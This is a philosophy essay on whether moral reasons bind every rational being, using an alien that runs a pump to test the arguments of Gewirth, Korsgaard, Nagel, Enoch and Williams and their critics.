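# Do moral reasons bind every intelligent being? The arguments and the alien-mind cases that test them

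## The question and the distinctions it depends on

Philosophers disagree about whether moral reasons apply to every being that can reason, or only to beings with certain desires and feelings. Most people assume that someone who causes needless suffering has a reason to stop, even if they do not care. The dispute is over whether any mind would have that reason, however different its desires and feelings are from human ones.

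Imagine a highly intelligent being that runs a pump on the ocean floor. A visitor tells it that the pump's vibration causes agony to the animals living nearby. The being checks the measurements, studies the animals' nervous systems and agrees. Then it sincerely asks why their agony should matter to it. It has missed no fact about the pump or the animals.

### Three separate claims

A visitor who insists that it should matter might have any of three claims in mind. The *grasp claim* is that every rational agent can understand moral reasons and their weight, so the being could come to see why agony counts against running the pump, and how heavily. The *binding claim* is that moral reasons apply to every rational agent, whatever it wants. If so, the agony counts against running the pump even if the being never sees this. The *motive claim* is that an agent who understands a moral reason will,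 if rational, be moved by it. People can and do hold these claims separately, though it is easy to defend one and assume that the others follow.

Someone who accepts the grasp claim but rejects the motive claim will usually cite the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgments but remains utterly indifferent to them. An amoralist at the pump would agree that running it is cruel and wrong, and would leave it on. Philosophers dispute whether such a person is possible. Danielle Bromwich (2013) defines motivational internalism as the thesis that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it, and an internalist will say that the amoralist doesn't mean what she says. Antti Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief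 in Moral Motivation*, grants that both sides can describe persuasive examples of actual and hypothetical people, so the amoralist alone probably cannot settle the dispute. The motive claim is also weaker than internalism as Bromwich defines it, because it covers only rational agents. A person in such despair that her moral judgments no longer motivate her is a counterexample to internalism, but not to the motive claim if her despair is a lapse of rationality.

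Nor does the binding claim need the motive claim. Moral realists hold that some moral judgments are literally true, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they need not think that moral facts move everyone who apprehends them. The encyclopedia's entry on reasons, *Reasons for Action*, likewise keeps the question of what *judging* that one has a reason involves apart from the question of what *having* one involves. (Bernard Williams's well-known argument that a reason must connect with an agent's existing motives is about having one.)

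Can a reason apply to a being that cannot recognize it? David Hume used this possibility against his opponents in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He argued that if wrongness lies in relations that reason merely discovers, then incest is as wrong among animals as among humans, because the relations are the same. Animals would have the same duties but lack the reason to perceive them, which Hume thought absurd. A defender of the binding claim can answer that it covers only rational agents and so excludes animals, but the same problem arises for a being that reasons superbly yet cannot recognize moral considerations.

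Ordinary ignorance is a milder version of the same thing. Alex Worsnip's *Immorality and Irrationality* describes a diner who doesn't know that the fish on the plate contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but the diner is not irrational for eating it. A diner who learns about the salmonella will stop eating, whereas the being at the pump already knows the relevant fact and fails to see that it counts as a reason. Some will say that an agent can only have reasons it could in principle recognise. If so, the binding claim depends on the grasp claim after all.

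A being might also understand morality well yet have no reason to comply with it. Philippa Foot compared morality with etiquette in a 1972 argument that Worsnip reconstructs. Etiquette requires a third-person reply to a third-person invitation. This rule applies even to people who do not care about it, but in Foot's view it gives them no reason to obey. An anthropologist can master the etiquette of a court she will never join, and the being at the pump might know human morality in the same way.

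Hume held something close to the motive claim but rejected the grasp claim. He thought morals excite passions and so influence what people do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* reads him as holding that purely rational beings without feelings, if there are any, could not understand moral distinctions. If he was right, the being at the pump may ask its question because it lacks the feelings that an answer would appeal to.

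### What it is for a fact to be a reason

A *normative reason* is a fact that counts for or against an act, whether or not anyone is moved by it. A discussion of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in The New York Review of Books gives the example of a driver who turns the wheel to avoid a pedestrian. The driver's wish to avoid the pedestrian explains what he did. The normative reason for turning the wheel exists whether or not he turns it, and it helps to explain his action only if he recognises it and acts on it.

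Scanlon treats being a reason as a relation with four places, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Being Realistic About Reasons* writes as R(p, x, c, a): fact p is a reason for agent x, in circumstances c, to do a. Reasons also compete, so it helps to add a fifth place for *weight*, w, which is how much the reason counts against others. At the pump, p is the fact that the vibration causes agony, x is the being, c includes the fact that it could switch the pump off, a is switching it off, and w is presumably large. The binding claim is then a claim about every agent who could fill the second place:

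> If a moral consideration favours doing something in certain circumstances, then it is a reason for every rational being in those circumstances to do it, and it has the same weight for all of them, whatever they want.

The circumstances must not include whether x cares about p. If they did, someone who thinks all reasons come from desires could accept the formula by counting "x wants to prevent agony" as one of the circumstances, and the formula would no longer state what the two sides disagree about.

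With that restriction, the claim still allows duties to vary widely. A parent and a stranger can have different duties to the same hungry child because their circumstances differ. A species that feels nothing when cut but suffers terribly in bright light would need to take more care with lamps than with knives, though the reason, that an act causes agony, is the same one humans have. So discovering aliens with an unfamiliar code of conduct would not refute the binding claim. Refuting it would take two rational agents in the same circumstances, facing the same fact and differing only in what they want, where the fact is a reason for one and not for the other.

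Weight matters because the being could concede that the agony counts slightly against the pump, but hold that the pump's output counts for far more. In *Against the Supremacy of Morality* (2012), Dale Dorsey distinguishes three strengths of connection between a moral requirement and what an agent has reason to do. Under Authority, the weakest, there is always some reason to do what morality requires, though other reasons might outweigh it every time. Under Permission, the moral act is always justified, but other acts may be justified too. Under Supremacy, the moral act is rationally required. Dorsey rejects Supremacy, partly because of cases like that of Andrea, who leaves for a distant college because it is important to her, although her bereaved parents badly need her at home. He finds it plausible that her choice is both immoral and rationally justified. Someone could agree with him about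 Andrea and still hold the binding claim, which requires the weight of moral reasons to stay the same whatever the agent wants, but allows other reasons to outweigh them.

The usual label for views in this area is *moral rationalism*, but the term has several meanings. Dorsey reserves it for Supremacy. Worsnip lists several other uses, including the view that a moral requirement always comes with some reason to comply, the view that people know moral truths through reason, and the psychological view that moral judgments come from reason and not from emotion. Even the view about reasons does not entail the binding claim. It says that *if* morality requires something of an agent, that agent has a reason to do it, and a person could accept this while denying that morality requires anything of the being at the pump.

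### Two meanings of "rational"

*Thin rationality* consists of true beliefs about how the world is, consistency, and skill in choosing means to one's ends. *Thick rationality* is thin rationality plus responding correctly to the reasons there are, including reasons about which ends to have. Thin rationality doesn't require true beliefs about what counts as a reason, because it would then include thick rationality.

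This contrast resembles Worsnip's distinction between structural rationality, which is coherence among a person's attitudes, and substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to reasons. In one of his examples, an assassin intends to kill her victim as violently as possible and believes that this means using a cleaver. She is incoherent if she does not then intend to use the cleaver, but it hardly follows that she has good reason to use it. In another, Ben wants to avoid doing anything wrong and knows that eating meat contributes to animal suffering, but sincerely believes that such suffering has little moral weight. If he is mistaken about this, he fails to respond to a reason he has, even though his attitudes are coherent. Worsnip holds that gross immorality, setting aside blameless ignorance, always involves substantive irrationality but need not involve structural irrationality.

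Worsnip supports this by comparing Ben to a flat-earther who thinks all scientists are in a conspiracy. The flat-earther's story may be coherent, but most people would call him irrational because he fails to treat good evidence as evidence. Worsnip thinks people should judge Ben the same way, because he fails to treat suffering as a reason. The comparison has some force, but the flat-earther also has a false belief about the planet, and so falls short even of thin rationality. Ben, as described, isn't wrong about any such fact, and a sceptic will say that this difference is exactly what the argument is about.

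If "intelligent" implicitly means thickly rational, the definition answers the question about the pump before anyone looks at the case. A thickly rational being by definition responds correctly to whatever reasons there are, so if there are moral reasons, it grasps those that apply to it and is moved by them. The binding claim then becomes very hard to test, though not true by definition, since its defender can dismiss any clever, consistent creature that is indifferent to moral reasons as not really intelligent.

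The binding claim can also be made to fail too easily. If a reason has to be something that thin rationality alone would lead an agent to act on, the claim fails unless consistency by itself turns out to demand moral ends, as some of Kant's successors argue. Worsnip argues that Foot shifts between the thick and thin senses of rationality. Foot assumes that if morality gave everyone reasons, immorality would always be irrational, which is plausible only in the thick sense. She then observes that a villain need not defeat his own purposes, which shows only that he can be rational in the thin sense. Worsnip, who makes a similar charge against Williams, admits that rebutting these arguments does not prove that morality gives everyone reasons, but he thinks the burden of proof then falls on those who deny it.

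The versions of the question worth arguing about use the thin sense of rationality. They are whether every agent that is rational in this sense can understand moral reasons, whether those reasons apply to all such agents, and whether an agent that understood them would be motivated by them.

### Understanding, prediction and sympathy

"Understand" also has two senses. *Predictive grasp* is being able to tell which acts others count as wrong, and how gravely. *Evaluative grasp* is seeing for oneself why a consideration counts, and how much. A person who finds nothing funny could, with enough study, learn to predict which jokes will get a laugh and which will get the biggest one. The being at the pump could likewise learn to predict human disapproval. It could rank a thousand cruelties in the order humans would without seeing why any of them should matter to it.

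Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that an agent has evaluative grasp, and disagreement with those around it is weak evidence that it lacks it. Someone raised among slaveholders who came to see what was wrong with slavery would have disagreed with her neighbours because she understood something they did not. Better evidence would come from how the agent judges new cases, where there is no settled opinion to copy, and from whether it can explain what makes one case worse than another.

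People also use the word "empathy" for two capacities that are easy to confuse. *Sympathy* is being moved, for another's sake, by their suffering or good. *Perspective-taking* is working out what another thinks or feels, with or without caring about it. A skilled torturer needs perspective-taking, but sympathy would hinder the torture. A toddler who offers her own blanket to a weeping adult has sympathy but little idea of what the adult wants.

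Whether moral understanding needs sympathy is a separate question. In the *Groundwork* (in the English selection *From Kant's Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*), Kant describes an upright man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to the sufferings of others, but helps them from duty. Kant thinks more highly of his conduct than of the warm-hearted man's. If Kant's description is psychologically possible, an agent can grasp a moral reason and act on it with very little sympathy. But the cold man patiently bears sufferings of his own, so he knows what pain feels like. His case does not show that a mind that had never felt anything could do the same.

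### Hume and Kant

The modern dispute goes back to the eighteenth century. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise*, David Hume wrote that he would not be going against reason if he preferred "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He added that it is no more contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, so his point was not about selfishness. On this view, which is thin rationality, a passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or leads a person to choose means that will not achieve the end. Even then, strictly, the fault lies in the judgment. Later in the *Treatise*, Hume argued that to show that right and wrong are "obligatory on every rational mind", his opponents would have to prove a connection with the will so necessary that it held in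 every well-disposed mind, however different those minds were in other respects. He thought nobody could prove this in advance, because only experience could reveal what moves a will. Hume was here treating the motive claim as part of the binding claim, which many later philosophers refuse to do.

Kant argued that a law with moral force must carry absolute necessity, a demand Hume thought impossible to meet. The command not to lie therefore cannot bind only humans and leave other rational beings free to ignore it. Since facts about human nature could at most support rules for humans, Kant concluded that the basis of obligation must lie in reason itself. Applying the law to humans still takes knowledge of human beings and judgment sharpened by experience. Kant did not expect every rational being to behave well, because a will may fail to know what is good, or may know it and act on contrary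 principles. As it stands, his argument shows what morality would have to be like if there is such a thing, but leaves open whether there is.

### What the evidence can test

Observing behaviour cannot settle the binding claim. A being that ignores agony may have no reason to stop, or may have one and disregard it, and its behaviour could be the same either way. The claim has to be judged by argument, chiefly arguments that agency itself commits every agent to morality and arguments over whether a reason must connect with what the agent wants. Imagined individuals and societies are used to test those arguments. If someone can fully describe a consistent agent that is indifferent to suffering, that is a problem for any supposed proof that thin rationality rules out such an agent. Surveys and experiments can show how widely people share the intuitions behind such cases, but not whether the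 intuitions are correct.

The grasp claim is easier to test by observation, once philosophical argument has settled what counts as understanding a value and whether understanding requires feeling. Studies of psychopathy and autism are relevant because sympathy and perspective-taking can be impaired separately. Artificial systems are relevant too, although their predictive grasp is much easier to test than their evaluative grasp. The useful cases for the motive claim are people who seem to understand a value but are not moved by it. These may include people with psychopathy and historical ideologues who reasoned their way to atrocity. Each case needs independent evidence that the person understood the value, because a defender of the motive claim will otherwise reply that the person did not.

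## Arguments that agency itself commits every agent to morality

The being at the pump cares nothing for the animals, but it runs the pump for a purpose, chooses means that work, and would presumably resist anyone who tried to cut the power. Some philosophers think this is enough to bind it to morality. They look for a commitment that no agent can reject while acting, because acting expresses it, and then try to derive moral reasons from it. If they succeed, morality binds every alien that acts, whatever it desires, and the binding claim holds even for agents that are rational only in the thin sense.

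Philosophers call this strategy *constitutivism* because it starts from what constitutes agency. Christine Korsgaard, David Velleman and Michael Smith have each developed a version. Alan Gewirth's argument has the same aim and is the easiest to check, because he claims that an agent who rejects morality contradicts itself.

### Gewirth's argument from purposes to rights

Gewirth published the argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* describes it as an attempt to justify universal human rights through claims that rational agents necessarily make. A teaching handout, Pomona College's *Gewirth’s Argument* (2021), sets it out in fourteen steps, several of which are proofs of other steps. The main line is:

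1. I do X for some purpose E.
2. So I regard E as good.
3. I cannot achieve my purposes without freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
4. So I must have freedom and well-being.
5. So I have a right to them, which means that everyone else ought at least not to interfere with them.
6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes, and not because of anything that sets me apart from other agents.
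7. So every agent with purposes has the same right.
8. So I ought to respect the freedom and well-being of those my actions affect, as well as my own.

Gewirth called the conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. The rights are "generic" because successful action of any kind requires freedom and well-being. "Good" in step 2 means only worth pursuing, so step 2 applies even to an alien that collects gravel for its own sake. The whole argument is in the first person. Gewirth argues that each agent must judge that its own freedom is valuable and that it has rights, and then he works out what those judgments commit it to. He does not assume at the start that freedom is valuable or that anyone has rights.

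The first problem is in step 5, which the handout proves by contradiction. If other people are permitted to take away my freedom, then it is permissible that I lack it, yet according to step 4 I must have it. This is a contradiction only if "must" and "permissible" belong to the same set of rules, and it isn't clear that they do. A collector at an auction can think "I must have that painting" and still accept that the other bidders are entitled to outbid her, because her "must" is about what her collection needs, not about what they may do. The being at the pump can likewise think that it must have power, and fight anyone who cuts the cable, without thinking that they have violated a right.

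Step 6 is easier to defend. If I claimed the right only because I am an American, I would have to accept that I'd lose it if I stopped being one, even though I would still need freedom and well-being just as much. An alien that claimed special rights because of its superior intelligence would face a similar problem. If it lost some of that intelligence but still had purposes, it would presumably still insist on its freedom.

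Most of the dispute is about Gewirth's move from "I must claim freedom and well-being" to "I must grant them to you". Whether it works depends on what sort of right step 5 establishes. The handout calls it a *prudential* right because it is grounded in the agent's own needs. If every agent has such a right, then every agent's own needs give it grounds for demanding that others leave it alone. I can accept that you have those grounds and still have no reason to do what you demand. Steps 7 and 8 would follow if step 5 had established a moral right, one that gives other people a reason to respect it. But steps 1 to 4 don't show that my needs are reasons for anyone else.

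Beyleveld (1991) defended the argument in a book, where he classified the criticisms it had received and blamed the resistance on misunderstandings of its method. A defender's best hope is to insist that agents cannot avoid making claims on one another. In a summary that Toddington quotes, Gewirth says that every agent "implicitly makes a deontic judgment", meaning a judgment about what someone ought to do, in claiming rights to freedom and well-being. It would be odd to tell you that you ought to leave me alone while thinking that you have no reason to. But an agent can protect its freedom without telling anyone what they ought to do, for example by locking the door.

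Even if the argument works, its conclusion covers only agents with purposes. The animals near the pump may be capable of agony but little else, and if so, the Principle of Generic Consistency doesn't directly protect them.

### Korsgaard's argument from reflection

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) argues that a simpler animal just acts on its desires, but a reflective being can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. It cannot act until it either endorses a desire or stops asking. So it needs a principle for deciding which desires to act on, and if its will is free, that principle must be its own.

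Korsgaard admits that almost any principle would suffice at this stage of her argument. Someone who treats each passing desire as a reason has a principle, and so does an egoist. An agent's *practical identity*, which she defines as "a description under which you value yourself", settles which principle it adopts. Someone might value herself as a mother, a psychiatrist or a citizen. These identities give her reasons, and her obligations come from what they forbid. A psychiatrist, for example, is obliged not to betray a patient's confidence because doing so would violate part of what she takes herself to be.

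But one can also ask why any of these identities should matter. Korsgaard answers that a reflective being needs *some* practical identity, because without one it would have no reasons and could not act. Someone who sees this and remains committed to being a mother or a citizen must therefore value being the kind of creature that needs such commitments. Korsgaard calls this valuing one's own humanity, but by "humanity" she means a reflective nature, which an intelligent octopus could have too. She briefly discusses alien scientists and thinks they would share the very general concepts of right and good, since doing science involves asking what one ought to believe. They might still disagree with humans about *what* is right and good.

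The step to valuing humanity is open to doubt. In Korsgaard, in *Valuing Our Humanity*, she reports that readers have questioned parts of this reasoning over the years. One worry is that the source of something valuable need not be valuable itself. Pearls form around irritants, and a jeweller who prizes the pearl need not prize the irritant. (Allan Gibbard's Caligula, an imagined emperor who consistently wants others to suffer, began as an objection to Korsgaard.)

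Even if the step works and the being at the pump must value its own reflective nature, Korsgaard admits that consistency alone does not require it to value anyone else's. Consistency can require me to accept that your humanity gives *you* reasons, just as mine gives me reasons, but I could accept that and still be permanently at odds with you. She makes the same criticism of Gewirth and of Nagel's early work.

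### Are reasons public?

Korsgaard tries to close the gap by arguing that reasons are public, and she models the argument on Ludwig Wittgenstein's case against a private language. Wittgenstein argued that nobody could have a language that was impossible in principle to communicate. Whatever seemed right to its one speaker would be right, so the speaker could never get a word wrong. Korsgaard thinks the same is true of reasons. A reason concerns what someone should do, and that person must be able to get it wrong, so a reason requires two parties, one to lay down the law and one to obey or disobey it. Within a single person, these are the thinking self and the acting self. She thinks that if I can bind myself in this way, I must also be able to bind you.

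She adds that it is very hard to ignore other people. If I call your name in the street, you can keep walking, but you will probably feel that you are slighting me, and you may call back an excuse. She takes the excuse as a sign that I have given you a reason to stop, even if you had a better reason to go on.

Two captains, Ruth and Karl, are racing for a wreck that holds the only spare air tanks within reach. Ruth radios that her crew will suffocate unless she gets there first. Karl speaks her language, believes her and understands why this is a reason for her to hurry. He works out that she is desperate enough to risk the shallow channel, so he blocks it. Ruth knows that Karl wants to sell the tanks to pay off his debts, and she uses this to guess how much damage to his ship he will accept. Each understands the other's reasons but treats them only as information about a rival.

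Most people would think Karl monstrous, but it is hard to say what he has failed to understand. He understands Ruth's words and recognizes that she has a reason, but he doesn't count it as a reason for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two ideas. A reason is *intersubjective* if one person can successfully communicate its force to another, and *essentially shared* if one person's having it gives everyone else a reason to help. The encyclopedia notes that the two are easy to confuse, partly because people describe both by saying that we can "share" reasons. Wittgenstein's argument gives some support to the view that reasons must be communicable, as Ruth's is, but Korsgaard needs Ruth's reason to be essentially shared.

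Korsgaard anticipates much of this. She imagines an egoist objecting that she has described only a psychological fact, that humans tend to give in to pressure from each other. In reply, she asks you to imagine that a stranger is tormenting you and you ask how he would like it if someone did that to him. He realises that he would not just dislike it but *resent* it, which means thinking that the other person ought to stop. If he would make that demand simply as a person, he has to accept the same demand from you. She thinks this argument always has some force, because anyone who hears your words as words has already acknowledged that you are someone.

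Karl has acknowledged that Ruth is someone, but he is still blocking the channel. If he would resent her doing the same to him, he has to explain why he may do it to her. A creature that hated being tormented and fought back hard, but never thought that its tormentor ought to stop, would have nothing to explain. The question "how would you like it?" often works on humans because nearly all of them are capable of resentment, but Korsgaard doesn't show that every agent must be capable of it.

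Her other example is more persuasive. A student asks to talk, the teacher is busy finishing a letter, and they settle on three o'clock the next day. Korsgaard thinks it is natural to say that they reason together and reach one shared decision. She thinks it would be strange to say that each consults private reasons and announces a result, again and again, until the two results happen to match. She seems right about the student and the teacher. But the second description fits plenty of hard bargaining quite well, and two agents could conduct all their dealings that way.

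### Nagel: one person among others

Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) approaches the same gap from how an agent thinks of itself. Nagel held that every reason has a general form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes and which comes to this:

> For every person p and every event A, if R is true of A, then p has a reason to promote A.

R is a description of the event. The reason is *agent-relative* if R refers back to p, as in "A will relieve p's pain", and *agent-neutral* if it does not, as in "A will relieve someone's pain". (Nagel's terms at the time were "subjective" and "objective".) Both kinds of reason apply to every person, so an egoist who thinks that everyone has a reason to relieve their own pain, and only their own, already has a universal principle, though an agent-relative one.

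Nagel argued that only agent-neutral reasons are consistent with believing that other people are real. He asks the agent to describe the world from an *impersonal standpoint*, which leaves out which person in it is the agent. If the agent really sees himself as one person among others, he should be able to make the same judgments from this standpoint as he makes in the first person, and they should motivate him equally. The judgment "I have a reason to relieve my pain" motivates me, but "That man has a reason to relieve his own pain" does not if I leave out the fact that I am that man. Nagel thought that someone whose reasons lose their force in this way is committed to a practical form of solipsism, because he treats himself as real in a sense in which other people are not. An agent-neutral reason keeps its force from the impersonal standpoint because it is a reason to relieve the pain whoever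 has it. In Korsgaard's summary, if it is good for me to have something, I must also regard it as good absolutely that I have it.

The egoist can reply that he never denied that other people are real. He believes that your pain feels as bad to you as his does to him, and that you have as strong a reason to relieve yours as he has to relieve his. He denies only that your pain gives *him* a reason to relieve it. Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, calls egoism "a wicked doctrine that is wickedly hard to refute", and points out that on this view my suffering alone gives you no reason to refrain from torturing me.

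Nicholas Sturgeon raised a more technical objection in 1974, which Thomas (2026) explains in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest* with an example from baseball. If I believe that the runner on first base has a reason to try to steal second, and I know that I am the runner, this impersonal belief can move me. To rule that out, Nagel must say that taking the impersonal standpoint requires me to set aside the fact that I am the runner. But he also has to assume that a judgment about reasons moves me only if I recognise, directly or by inference, that it gives *me* a reason. Together, these assumptions imply that no impersonal judgment can move anyone. The altruist therefore fails Nagel's test along with the egoist, and Nagel gave up the argument.

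Thomas, writing in an undergraduate philosophy journal, tries to revive it without the claims about motivation. He imagines an impersonal observer who knows every fact about everyone's experience and controls everyone's actions. The observer has no reason to favour person A over person B. If "you" then jumped from the observer's position into A's mind, Thomas argues, discovering that you are A would teach you nothing new, because the observer already knew that A feels like A. He concludes that "it's mine" cannot create a reason to favour A.

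The egoist can accept all of this without needing a new fact. He thinks A's pain gives A a reason that it doesn't give B, and an all-knowing observer could know that too. The observer's own lack of a reason to favour A is irrelevant, since the observer isn't A. Thomas comes close to stating a further problem himself. He says his observer treats everyone's interests equally because there is no reason to do otherwise, not because there is a reason to promote anyone's interests. An alien persuaded by the argument could therefore stop giving its own pain special weight and conclude that nobody's pain matters. To conclude instead that pain matters, it would have to keep believing that its own pain matters but stop believing that it matters because the pain is its own.

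Nagel later stopped arguing that the egoist is inconsistent. He imagined two burn victims in neighbouring hospital beds, one of whom asks how the other's pain could give him a reason to want the other to have a painkiller. Nagel thought the question crazy, because the answer is obviously that the pain is awful. He likewise thought that Hume's man who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger is unreasonable, even if he does not contradict himself. This is a plausible claim about thick rationality, but it does not show that a consistent alien has made a mistake it could discover by checking its own commitments.

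### Why be an agent?

In *Agency, shmagency* (2006), David Enoch objects to the whole constitutivist strategy by imagining a *shmagent*, a being very like an agent except that it lacks whatever commitment the constitutivist says all agents have. Korsgaard, for example, came to argue that agents necessarily aim to constitute themselves as unified selves. If told that lacking this aim means it isn't an agent, a shmagent can reply that it is content not to be one.

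The usual comparison is with chess, where players have to move the bishop diagonally because otherwise they are playing a different game. But you have a reason to move it that way only if you have a reason to play chess. Enoch thinks constitutivists must likewise show that we have a reason to be agents. That would itself be a claim about what we have reason to do, the kind of claim they hoped to explain.

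A shmagent could simply be an alien that models the world, makes plans and builds pumps without ever asking whether its desires are reasons. Korsgaard could say that it isn't an agent in her sense, but then her argument would not apply to it, and a very capable creature would be exempt.

The best-known reply is that nobody can step outside agency. You can leave a chess game, but deciding to leave agency would itself be an exercise of agency. Even asking "why should I be an agent?" is asking for a reason, which is something agents do. Enoch replies in *Shmagency revisited* (2011) that being unable to stop doing something is not the same as having a reason to do it. If captors forced a prisoner to play chess for the rest of her life, she could still ask why she should care about winning.

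Other philosophers think Enoch asks for too much. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there is no reason to be an agent. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, thinks that both sides misidentify the source of the authority of agency's norms, and that this authority does not depend on agency being inescapable. Paakkunainen's point seems right, since someone can have reasons as a parent without having had any reason to become one. But it defends only the norms that agency does contain. It doesn't help Gewirth show that my needs give you reasons, or help Korsgaard show that the reasons Karl can understand are reasons he has.

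### What an alien that plans and acts is committed to

An alien that plans takes on some commitments. If it intends to keep the pump running and believes that this requires power, it must secure the power or give up the plan. If it reflects on its desires, it also has the idea of one consideration counting for more than another. So when the being at the pump asks why the animals' agony should matter to it, it already understands what it is for something to matter. This supports the grasp claim a little, but a being can have the concept of a reason without seeing that agony is one.

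It can also work out that other agents have their own reasons, which it would be foolish to ignore. It might therefore keep treaties with neighbours strong enough to damage the pump. The animals are too weak to do that, so it has no such motive to spare them.

Gewirth's and Korsgaard's arguments have much more force against an alien that makes claims on others. Suppose the visitor cuts the power and the alien protests that the visitor had no right to. The alien then has to explain why it has a right that the visitor lacks, and "because I'm me" is a poor answer. Even then, what it owes the animals is a separate question, because they make no claims that it could recognise as like its own. If the alien repairs the cable without protesting, these arguments do not show that it has contradicted itself.

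## Arguments over whether a reason must connect with what the agent wants

An alien that repairs its cable without protesting may be consistent and still have a reason to stop the pump, since people often overlook reasons without contradicting themselves. Bernard Williams's view implies that the alien has no such reason if nothing it cares about would lead it to stop. If he was right, moral reasons bind every intelligent being only if every rational agent has motives that lead to morality.

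### Williams's argument

In *Internal and External Reasons*, Williams (1981) distinguishes two readings of "A has a reason to do X". On the internal reading, the sentence is true only if doing X would serve one of A's motives. On the external reading, it can be true whatever A's motives are.

The internal reading doesn't imply that every desire gives a reason. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. If he mixes it with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain why, and he acts rationally given that belief. But Williams says he has no reason to drink it and only thinks he does. A person can also have a reason without knowing it, as with the diner who doesn't know about the salmonella.

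Williams has a broad view of deliberation. It includes finding means to an end, working out how to fit two projects together, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and settling what would make for an entertaining evening. Vividly imagining an outcome can destroy a desire for it or create a new one. The motives from which an agent deliberates include loyalties, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation, and they need not be selfish. An *internal reason* is a reason that an agent could come to act on by deliberating soundly from its present motives.

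His main example comes from Henry James's story about Owen Wingrave, whose family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated. His family would not withdraw their claim on learning this, so they must mean it in the external sense. Williams asks what could make it true. His argument runs roughly as follows:

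1. If something is a reason for action, someone could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain the action.
2. Nothing can explain an intentional action unless it motivates the agent.
3. An external reason could exist even if Owen had no motive to enlist, so it could not explain his enlisting by itself. His coming to *believe* that family tradition is a reason could explain it.
4. But once Owen believes this, he has a motive, and an internal reason statement is true of him. So the external claim must be about Owen as he is now. It must mean that if he deliberated correctly, he would come to believe it and acquire the motive.
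5. Owen has no present motive from which he could deliberate his way to the new one. If he had, he would have had an internal reason all along.
6. So it is very plausible that all external reason statements are false.

Step 1 alone doesn't settle Owen's case, because family tradition could be *someone's* reason for enlisting, and presumably was his grandfather's. Williams needs steps 4 and 5 to reach a conclusion about Owen. They assume that Owen can come to see a reason correctly only by deliberating from motives he already has, and most of Williams's critics attack this assumption.

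The example also supports Williams's view more than it should. Most readers think Owen has no reason to enlist, but many think so because family tradition is a poor reason for anyone to become a soldier. They might say the same about a cousin who longed to please the family. A better test is a case where the reason seems good and only the motive is missing.

In *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame* (1995), Williams restates his view and applies it to blame. He imagines a man who treats his wife badly. Someone tells the man that he has a reason to be nicer to her, because she is his wife, and he answers that he does not care. Further questions reveal no other motive to appeal to. Williams is willing to call the man selfish and brutal and to say that it would be better if he were nicer, but not to say that he has a reason to be nicer.

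The same goes for an alien with no relevant motive. We may call it cruel or dangerous, and Williams's argument gives us no reason to leave its cable alone, but it would be false to tell the alien that it has a reason to stop.

It would be hard to know whether an alien was in this position. Williams notes that when someone who needs medicine claims to have no interest in his health, we often suspect that at some level he must want to be well. The being at the pump might likewise have a motive that nobody has thought to look for. Perhaps it takes pride in efficient machinery and has never noticed that vibration wastes energy. It would then have an internal reason to damp the vibration, but would lose that reason if it stopped caring about efficiency.

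Williams's view is attractive partly because it respects the idea that a reason is supposed to be a reason *for* someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to keep moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values and projects. Owen's family makes this kind of alienating demand when they insist that he enlist. However carefully he thinks about his life, he will find nothing in it that favors enlisting.

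### Korsgaard: what can reason do?

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) contrasts Williams with Kant, who thought that knowing what is right gives a person a reason to do it regardless of their desires. Korsgaard replied in 1986 that Williams's argument assumes an answer to the question of whether reasons depend on desires.

In "Skepticism about Practical Reason", Christine Korsgaard accepts that a reason must be able to motivate people, but only insofar as they are rational. Rage or depression can stop someone from taking even the obvious means to an end they care about, and this failure doesn't show that they had no reason to act. So when a moral consideration doesn't move someone, we need to know whether they are being irrational, and that depends on what the principles of practical reason are. If one of them is a moral principle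 of the kind Kant proposed, sound deliberation could lead every rational agent to it, whatever motives they started with, and moral reasons would then be internal reasons for everyone.

Williams could accept most of this. He never claimed that reasoning cannot produce new motives, and he placed the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it can do so without drawing on existing ones. Korsgaard's reply shows that his argument cannot refute the claim that moral reasons bind every intelligent being until someone settles which motives deliberation can produce. But to establish that claim, she still needs a principle that binds every agent. Her own argument from reflection seems not to cover an alien that makes no claims on others.

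### McDowell: conversion

John McDowell argued that a person can come to see a reason correctly without deliberating. Suppose a man who grew up around dogfights thinks of them as sport. Then he nurses an injured dog, and afterward he cannot bear to watch a fight. He did not reason his way there from anything he cared about before. McDowell would call this a conversion, and he thinks a conversion can bring someone to see a reason that was there all along. If so, step 4 of Williams's argument is wrong, because the external claim can mean that the man would be motivated if he saw the matter correctly, however he came to see it.

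Conversions also go the other way. A gentle man who falls in with the dogfighters may say that he finally understands courage. We can say that the first man now sees more clearly and the second less clearly only if we already have a view about which considerations are reasons. McDowell can accept this, because he doesn't think anyone has to justify morality to people outside it, and we use our own standards to decide who sees well in other matters too. But an alien that runs pumps could defend its own standards in the same way.

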